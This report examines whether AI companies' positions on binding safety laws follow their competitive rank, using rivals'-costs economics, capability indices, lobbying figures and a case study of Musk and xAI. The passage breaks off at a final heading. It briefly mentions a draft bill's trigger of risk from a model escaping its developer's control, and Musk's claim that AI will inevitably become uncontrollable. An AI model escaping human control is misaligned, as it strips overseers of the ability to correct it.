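# AI firms whose stances on safety rules do not match their place in the race

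## The claim that market rank decides a firm's stance

In August 2024 Elon Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill to put legal safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His AI company, xAI, was about a year old. Google, Meta and OpenAI, all larger and longer established, fought the bill, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024).

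A common theory of AI politics holds that companies at the front of the race want binding safety rules because such rules burden weaker rivals more, and that companies further back resist them for the same reason. The more general claim, that leading and lagging AI firms take opposite sides on binding safety rules because of their rank, is called the leader-laggard pattern.

In this claim, a firm's rank is its place relative to its competitors at a given date, on a stated measure such as model capability, revenue or computing power. A leader is at or near the top on that measure, and a laggard is clearly behind but still trying to compete. A binding safety rule is a legal duty aimed at severe risks from advanced AI and enforceable against every firm in its scope, so voluntary pledges do not count. A firm's stance is what it says and does about a particular rule, including letters, registered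 positions, lobbying, political spending and lawsuits.

### From rank to stance

The theory is a chain. A firm has a rank; a rule changes the firm's profit by an amount that depends on that rank; the change in profit gives the firm an interest in the rule's passage or defeat; and the stance follows the interest. In symbols, firm i gains from a rule if

G_i − C_i > 0

where C_i is the rule's cost to the firm itself, from compliance and delay, and G_i is what the firm gains because the rule burdens or slows its rivals. If the difference is positive the firm should support the rule, and if it is negative the firm should oppose it. The inequality does not contain rank at all. Rank enters through a further assumption, that G_i is large and C_i small for leaders and the other way round for laggards, and a good deal hangs on that assumption.

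If a law required every developer of advanced models to pay for an outside audit costing $10 million a year, a company with $6 billion in revenue would spend 0.17% of it on the audit, and a company with $100 million would spend 10%. That expense could decide whether investors put more money into the smaller company. But the larger company would also be $10 million poorer, and being able to afford the audit more easily doesn't give it a reason to want the law. It would benefit only if the law led the smaller company to raise its prices, release its next model later or close, and some of that company's customers switched to the larger one. Even if the smaller company closed and all its customers switched, the larger company would come out ahead only if it earned more than $10 million a year in profit on the $100 million in new sales.

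### Raising rivals' costs

The reasoning is older than the AI industry. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) describe how a dominant firm can hurt its competitors without a price war. Selling below cost loses money at once in the hope of profits later, and a large firm loses it faster than its small victim does. Raising the victim's costs avoids this. Even if the rival stays in the market, higher costs soon make it cut output, and the dominant firm can then raise its price or take a larger share. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs, and note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

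Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors, which take the price as given. Some measure raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The dominant firm is sure to gain if

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)] > ΔAC

where s is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the responsiveness of customers' demand to price, and η is the responsiveness of the small firms' supply to price. The left side is the amount by which the dominant firm can raise its price while selling as much as before. With the invented values s = 0.5, ε = 1 and η = 2, it comes to half of ΔMC. So a rule that adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit pays off for the dominant firm as long as it adds less than $1 to its own.

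Even in the model from which the theory descends, rank alone does not determine whether a rule helps or hurts a firm. The popular version of the theory tends to leave out two limits on the gain that follow from the formula. If customers can easily switch to a product that the rule does not reach, such as a foreign model, ε is large and the gain shrinks towards zero. The possible price rise also shrinks as the dominant firm's share approaches the whole market, because there is hardly any competition left for the rule to burden.

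Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to legislation. They treated lobbying as a kind of auction, in which each group of firms will spend up to what it stands to gain or lose from a rule. They found that a rule helps a group if it raises the market price by more than the group's average cost, and that the price rises with the cost of the last and most expensive units on the market. The audit example fits this poorly, because an annual audit is a fixed cost, the same however much the company sells, and so gives an established rival little reason to charge more per unit. An audit rule can help a leader mainly by driving out weak firms or keeping new ones from starting, since a company weighs every cost before it enters a market. Salop and his co-authors thought newcomers were the better target anyway, because established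 firms have already sunk their money, have more to lose, and will pay more to defeat the rule.

They also noted that a rule can make consumers better off while raising some producers' profits. A leader's gain from a safety law therefore does not show that the law is a racket. But if a rule is not a plausible way of raising rivals' costs, their analysis can rule out the self-interested explanation.

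### Stigler and regulatory capture

The theory also rests on an account of politics by the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry with political power would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His detailed example was the railways' fight against trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across 48 states, weight limits were stricter where the average rail haul was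 short, which is where trucks competed best.

Stigler was writing mostly about whole industries, or about incumbents against newcomers. He did not claim that the strongest firm within an industry gets its way, and one of his tables is evidence against it. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. Stigler's work therefore does not explain the leader-laggard pattern without Salop and Scheffman's argument about unequal costs.

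Later readers have qualified Stigler's claim. Fifty years after his article appeared, an essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman also takes a less absolute view, but still holds that firm size matters. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and large firms manage it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules may still have done more good than harm.

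Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry, whether by shaping rules against rivals or by weakening the rules. Most discussions of it start from Stigler's article, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Capture does not require bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulators often know much less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. It also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts more weight on new rules, and describes technology companies that call for regulation, help to write it and end up with a legal environment that entrenches them.

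Critics were applying this to AI by 2023, after the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that such appeals could entrench the two companies, since compliance has substantial fixed costs that large companies can better afford. The worry grew in 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) each published a proposal for regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that all three firms already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, which start-ups would find much harder.

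Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the charge more bluntly. The column is by Erick Erickson, who discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of it. It argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot, and that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop the start-ups. That last claim is doubtful. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's own draft bill covers only developers of very large models that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The $100 million company in the audit example would have no obligations under it unless its research budget exceeded $1 billion, ten times its revenue. If thresholds like these survive, the burden will fall on rivals large enough to be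 covered but too small to absorb the costs easily.

Other critics point to timing. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that she found it suspicious for American companies to ask for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) were undercutting them on price. She also thinks the companies' safety worries are real. But a slower pace in the United States would protect these companies from Chinese competitors only if some rule applied to those competitors too. Otherwise it raises the American firms' costs while their customers can easily switch to the competitors, which is the case where ε is large.

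Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to the same company for nearly the opposite reason. According to the article, the bill would let the government act only against enormous harms and could override stronger state laws. Both complaints describe regulatory capture in the broad sense, but they imply different benefits to the company. A rule that rarely applies places little burden on the company behind it or on its rivals.

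### Two versions with opposite signs

Critics who talk of fixed costs and moats argue that leaders gain from rules and laggards lose. This is the rivals'-costs version of the theory. The same inequality gives the reverse result if the main burden of a rule is delay. A rule that holds up the release of the most capable models hurts the company that has such a model ready. A company well behind has nothing to hold up, and it has time to close the gap while the leader waits for approval. Its C_i is close to zero and its G_i may be large. In this catch-up version, laggards support rules that slow the leaders, and leaders oppose them.

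| Version | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals'-costs | G − C > 0: supports the rule | G − C < 0: opposes it |
| Catch-up | G − C < 0: opposes the rule | G − C > 0: supports it |

The catch-up version is less familiar but plausible. Salop and his co-authors showed that the same rule can be worth different amounts to different firms, which leaves room for it, and Stigler's small refineries benefited from a political process that their larger competitors did not control. However, Axios remarked that the people with "the most to lose from an AI slowdown" were lobbying hardest for regulation, which is consistent with the rivals'-costs version but hard to reconcile with the catch-up version.

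The two versions of the theory predict opposite stances, so whether a stance is an exception depends on the version and the measure of rank. A laggard's support for a strict bill contradicts the rivals'-costs version, but the catch-up version predicts it. Anyone who switches versions from case to case can explain every stance after the fact. This report uses the rivals'-costs version unless it says otherwise, because critics of the AI companies usually have that one in mind.

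### The rules in dispute

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing-power threshold. Kohler lists the main duties as publishing a safety protocol, being able to shut a model down, and undergoing a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Kohler and Klaus 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*).

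A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires similar disclosures from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

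According to Tom's Hardware, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, without creating a new regulator. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) attacks the plan for replacing state laws with almost nothing. Such preemption lowers C_i for leaders and laggards alike, so a company's support for it is weak evidence of its rank.

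The federal proposals of 2026 differ mostly over who may stop a model. Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Anthropic's draft bill keeps the blocking power narrow. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

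The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, relies on licensed private assessors. Its heaviest duty, continuing assessment by one of them, applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X. This reverses the audit example, because only the biggest firms would bear the duty. The newsletter still warns that a shortage of assessors could shut new companies out. The bill was still changing at the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws, and that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

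## Measuring who leads and what each firm wants

The theory starts with a firm's rank, but a firm can be first on one measure and far behind on another. In August 2024, as California's legislature was finishing SB 1047, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o 129.1, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B 129.0 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 127.1. Yet Anthropic's revenue was a fraction of OpenAI's. The rivals'-costs version of the theory predicts that the leader will want the bill most, so it points to Anthropic only if rank is measured by capability rather than revenue.

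Even the order on the index is uncertain, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the ranges for all four models overlap. Epoch AI also estimated these scores in 2026, so nobody at Anthropic could have looked up the company's first place at the time.

### Five firms at four dates

The capability scores below are for each company's best-scoring model. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train that model, in trillions of trillions. An asterisk marks Epoch AI's speculative estimates, and a dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

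| Measure and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, August 2024 (Epoch) | 129.1 | 130.0 | 127.1 | 129.0 | – |
| Capability, September 2025 (Epoch) | 150.0 | 146.9 | 146.2 | 133.0 | 147.1 |
| Capability, July 2026 (Epoch, models released by mid-June) | 161.3 | 161.0 | 155.1 | 154.6 | 154.3 |
| Capability, November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, version 5) | 57 | 65 | 59 | 50 | – |
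| Training computation, August 2024 | – | 27* | – | 38 | 30 |
| Training computation, September 2025 | 66* | – | – | 2.2 | 500* |
| Training computation, July and November 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Revenue, August 2024 | well above Anthropic's | a fraction of OpenAI's | – | – | – |
| Revenue, later dates | – | – | – | – | – |

The three Epoch rows come from one edition of the index, so their scores are comparable. The November row comes from a different index, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and is useful only for ranking the firms within that row. Scores from different versions of that index are not comparable either. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50 because the tests had become harder, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

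Revenue is the weakest part of the table. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue shows little about their place in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies in 2024 and did not have to publish accounts.

Meta was level with OpenAI in August 2024, 17 points behind in September 2025 and about 7 behind by July 2026. xAI fell from second place to last between September 2025 and July 2026, although by then the bottom three firms were within a point of each other. Anthropic was third in September 2025 because it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 29th. Until then it was fourth, and its best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 144.3.

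Ranking the firms by computing power gives yet another order. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took seven to eight times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, yet it scored three points lower. But GPT-5 also took far less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier and trained with about 380 trillion trillion operations. One model's training run is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a company has.

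### xAI in August 2024

xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, two weeks before Musk came out for SB 1047. Epoch AI has no score for that first version. The update of December 2024 scored 130.8, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in August. If the update was at least as good as the original, then Grok-2 in August was at best about level with the leading models. By December that was no longer near the top, since Anthropic had reached 134.3 in October and OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 136.6 in September.

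Grok-2 took about as much computation to train as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and somewhat less than Llama 3.1-405B. xAI's large computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had only just started up that summer. The company's next model, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025 and took about 350 trillion trillion operations to train, nearly 12 times as many as Grok-2 and almost as many as GPT-4.5.

In August 2024, xAI was a laggard in sales but was about to join the leaders in computing power. It was close to them in capability, though perhaps still far enough behind to count as a laggard. Whether Musk's support for the bill was a laggard's support therefore depends on the measure used.

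### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from that day to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84.

Going by the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data, the lead passed from one company to another about eight times, and OpenAI held it for roughly four-fifths of the period. Anthropic and Google each held it twice, for between three and twelve weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the movement between companies because it counts models, and in many cases one OpenAI model replaced another.

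Some of these changes may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error, and it re-estimates old scores as new tests come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. In the edition used for the table above, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3.

Between SB 1047's introduction in February 2024 and Newsom's veto that September, first place on the index changed hands between OpenAI and Anthropic four times, beginning and ending with OpenAI. If a company's stance depended on whether it held first place, the two companies would have swapped sides on the bill each time.

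So short a lead can hardly drive a stance that lasts years. A law takes months to pass, often starts to apply a year or more later, and then imposes costs for as long as it stays in force. A company therefore cares about G − C added up over all those years, and to estimate that it has to guess its future rank. If a typical lead lasts seven weeks, being first today helps little with the guess. Legislators and allies also stop trusting a company that changes sides often.

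A defender of the theory can fairly reply that the leader-laggard pattern only requires a firm to be at or near the top, and OpenAI has been there throughout. But Anthropic was also near the top at most of these dates, and so was Google at some of them. If all three count as leaders, the theory predicts the same stance for all three and cannot explain any disagreement between them.

Measures that change more slowly are better candidates. Revenue depends on contracts and habits that outlast a single model release. A company with a large income from another business, like Google or Meta, can pay for compliance whether its latest model is first or fifth. Computing power depends on data centres, which take a long time to plan and build, though a determined company can move quickly, as xAI did within a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the world's new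 AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Revenue is the measure most closely connected to the theory, as the audit example showed.

### Did Google take the lead in November 2026?

Google's rank in 2026 depended heavily on which index is used. Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the Artificial Analysis index when Google released it in February, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The same model ranked third on the Epoch index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. By the summer, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index and outside the top 15, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

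The Gemini 4 models made Google competitive again, but the claim that they took the lead in November is right on one index and wrong on two others. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports. The index confirms this. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the same score, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and two above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But this lead began in October and was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a day before Carbon became available to developers through Google's programming interface, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 put Anthropic back in front with a score of 65 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber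 Model*).

Google's brief lead was also lucky in its timing. Artificial Analysis had made the biggest change yet to its method only a day earlier, according to the Czech report *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in Hospodářské noviny. The new version has many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks and suits expensive American models. The scores of Chinese open-weight models fell by tens of per cent overnight, so a company's rank can evidently change even when its products don't.

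In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the Epoch index on 23 October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and close behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Bogaart and colleagues report that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174.

Google did lead on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena's overall ranking in first place in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. In the next week's edition, Google had the top three places, Meta was fourth, and no OpenAI or xAI model was in the top ten. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the other two indices, was seventh. Arena's votes measure what users like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do, and Arena treats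 close scores as ties.

Which firm leads also depends on the type of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that in autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall on the Epoch index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. At that time, one could cite a respectable ranking to call Google, Anthropic or OpenAI the leader. A fair test of the theory therefore has to choose a measure of leadership before looking at the firms' stances.

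### Reading a stance

Firms' stances are better documented than their ranks, but some records are stronger evidence than others. The clearest record is a registered position on a bill. In California, companies and other groups send letters to the committee considering a bill, and the committee's staff list the supporters and opponents in their analysis. A registered position applies to one version of one bill on a known date.

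Two common positions lie between support and opposition. "Oppose unless amended" means the company opposes the current text but will drop its opposition if the legislature makes certain changes. It may then support the bill or say nothing more. "Support if amended" means the company does not yet support the bill but will if the legislature makes certain changes.

It is sensible to code both by the text as it stands on that date. "Oppose unless amended" then counts as opposition. "Support if amended" counts as conditional support, a separate category, and becomes support only if the company endorses the new text after seeing it. Counting it as full support from the start would make the rivals'-costs version look better whenever the company is a leader and worse whenever it is a laggard.

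The changes a company requests to a bill matter more than how it labels its position. If a bill requires a yearly outside audit and fines companies that skip it, a company that asks for six more months to prepare is a conditional supporter. One that asks for the audit to be voluntary opposes the bill, even if its letter is labeled "support if amended", because that change would leave the bill with no binding duty.

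Other evidence needs more caution:

- A lawsuit against a rule is strong evidence of opposition, because it is expensive, public and aimed at a particular law. A company may still object to only one part of that law.
- A trade association speaks for many members, and some of them may disagree with it or not care. Its position is weak evidence about any one member unless that member repeats it.
- Political spending goes to candidates and campaigns, who have views on many subjects. It reveals a stance on a rule only if the group that spends the money names the rule as its reason.
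- A chief executive's call for "regulation" in general is not a stance on anything, since it costs nothing and commits the company to no text. An owner's public statement about a named bill does count, though for less than a formal letter from the company.

If a company's words and actions conflict, its stance should be judged by whichever is more specific and required more sacrifice from the company. Silence should be treated as missing data, because a company that takes no position may be indifferent or may be leaving the lobbying to its trade association. Bills also change, so a company can oppose a bill in June and support it in August without having changed its mind.

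### What lobbying totals can show

US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times. That was about twice as much as a year earlier for OpenAI and three times as much for Anthropic (정, 2026, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*). Together they spent $3.17 million, more than half of their six-month total, in the second quarter, when Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

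These sums are still small next to what the older technology companies spend. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same six months, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is more than Anthropic spent in the first nine months of the year, although Meta was well behind Anthropic on both the Epoch and the Artificial Analysis index. A company's lobbying budget seems to depend more on its size and age than on the quality of its models.

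The totals also cover many subjects besides safety rules. According to UA.News, Anthropic lobbied in the third quarter on children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI lobbied on copyright and antitrust, as well as on safety oversight and security assessments of frontier models. The disclosures list the subject and the amount, but a company does not have to say which side it took. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry was lobbying for government support as much as against regulation. The federal figures also leave out money the companies spent on lobbying in California, where legislators wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and in New York, where they wrote the RAISE Act.

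## Elon Musk's support for California's SB 1047

Musk announced his support on X on 26 August 2024. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, but said California should "probably" pass the bill. The only reason he gave was that he had argued for over 20 years that AI should be regulated like any other product or technology that is "a potential risk to the public" (The Washington Times, 2024).

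The State Assembly passed the bill two days later. Fortune (2024) called Musk's support unexpected, and he seems to have been the only head of a large AI developer who backed the bill. OpenAI had come out against it the week before, and Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic had pressed for amendments, which made clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public. It then declined to support or oppose the final text, as Fortune (2024) reported after the veto.

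Musk's supporters often add that he backed SB 1047 even though it would bind his own company. His post supporting the bill does not mention xAI, but reporters made the connection in articles such as *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024), which noted that the bill would apply to xAI even if Musk kept his promise to leave California. It would have covered only xAI's future models, starting with Grok 3. The bill's threshold was 100 trillion trillion computing operations, more than three times what Grok-2 took to train but well below the figure for Grok 3.

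### Earlier calls for regulation

Musk's claim that he has advocated AI regulation for 20 years is hard to confirm, because his best-known calls for it go back only about half as far. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI might need national or international oversight. In July 2017 he urged a meeting of US state governors to regulate AI before something went badly wrong. He founded xAI only in 2023, so he cannot have made either statement to help that company.

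The next call is harder to separate from his business interests. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. According to a court filing by xAI, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company began developing its own models in March and April 2023. It gave the first, Grok-1, a limited release that November.

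Strictly speaking, Musk did not break the terms of the letter, since Grok-1 was much weaker than GPT-4. For the same reason, the pause would not have restricted xAI, which could have hired engineers and collected data while OpenAI, the only company that already had a model as capable as GPT-4, was held back.

### What xAI did

Musk's post states his own opinion, and as the owner of several companies he may care about things beyond xAI's finances, including his reputation, his personal disputes and the future of humanity. But he controls xAI more tightly than most chief executives control their companies, so his opinion is a better guide to xAI's stance than theirs would be to their own companies' stances.

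xAI itself seems to have done nothing for the bill. Google, Meta and Anthropic all registered positions with the legislature, but there is no known letter or registered position from xAI. A month after Musk posted his support, Fortune's report on the veto still relied on that post as the evidence of it. It is unknown whether xAI's staff spoke to legislators in private.

xAI's safety practices at the time make the endorsement stranger. One of the bill's main duties was to write and publish a safety protocol. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published something of the kind by August 2024. xAI had not, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one by the following February. It released a draft that February, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its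 main competitors usually publish with a new model. Musk had therefore endorsed a duty that would have required more new work from his own company than from some of the companies that opposed it.

In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code and the AI Act harmed innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and Meta signed none of it. Signing a voluntary code is weaker evidence than supporting a binding rule, but here the company acted in its own name.

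xAI then went to court against two state laws. California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary has to cover 12 categories of information, including where the data came from, how much there is and how the developer cleaned it. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

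xAI also argues in the motion that consumers care how well a model performs, so the only parties likely to benefit from the disclosures are competitors, who could use them to copy its models. This argument suits a company whose models are worth copying, and xAI claims that its models have "consistently topped performance benchmarks", although none of them had ever led the Epoch index. A company that knew it was behind might have welcomed a law that made OpenAI and Google describe their data. But developers have other reasons to keep their sources secret, such as the risk of copyright suits, and lawyers asking for an injunction have good reason to make the secrets sound valuable.

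Other developers have been more willing to accept the law. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*).

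AB 2013 does not target severe risks, so it is not a safety rule in the sense used here, but the lawsuit could affect laws that are. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling along those lines could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that the company plausibly wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. xAI's other conduct only partly supports his reading. It published a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and neither of its lawsuits challenges SB 53 directly.

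The other lawsuit concerns Colorado's SB 24-205, which also had little to do with catastrophic risk. The law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, xAI calls itself "a leading frontier AI developer" and argues that the law would force it to make Grok repeat the state's political views. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). A magistrate judge put enforcement on hold that month at the joint request of the parties (HR Dive (2026)), and Colorado later replaced the law with a narrower one, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

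### What Musk said in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis published his plan for an industry-funded standards body, and Musk was among the rivals who praised it, according to Axios. But in August Musk told the staff of Cursor, an AI coding software company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He said that SpaceX, which by then also owned xAI, therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), relaying the remarks from The Information in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that it hardly matters who builds an uncontrollable machine first.

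Around 1 September, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Musk said that new technologies should be "default legal" and that excessive regulation, especially in Europe, slows innovation and favours established companies over start-ups. The fullest account is a weak source, a forum user's post summarising a video (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*). But Knudsen (2026, *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*) also reported that week that Musk thinks Europe's AI rules greatly slow development.

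Less than two weeks later, when Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace, Musk posted "Dario is right". But 정 reported that Musk was wary of letting the large AI companies write the industry's rules through a joint oversight body. This seems inconsistent with his praise for Hassabis's plan, though he may have seen that plan differently because Hassabis wants the federal government to oversee the body.

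In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development. Musk, who had signed a letter asking for much the same thing in 2023, replied, "It's a Brave New World" (Rediff's *Brave new world*), which doesn't make clear whether he still supports a pause.

He also spent heavily on Republicans in that month's elections. Rediff, citing NBC News, reports around $250 million for congressional candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) gives a total of almost $500 million and reports that Musk now feels "foolish" about it. This spending is weak evidence of his stance on any AI rule.

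### Did he simply believe it?

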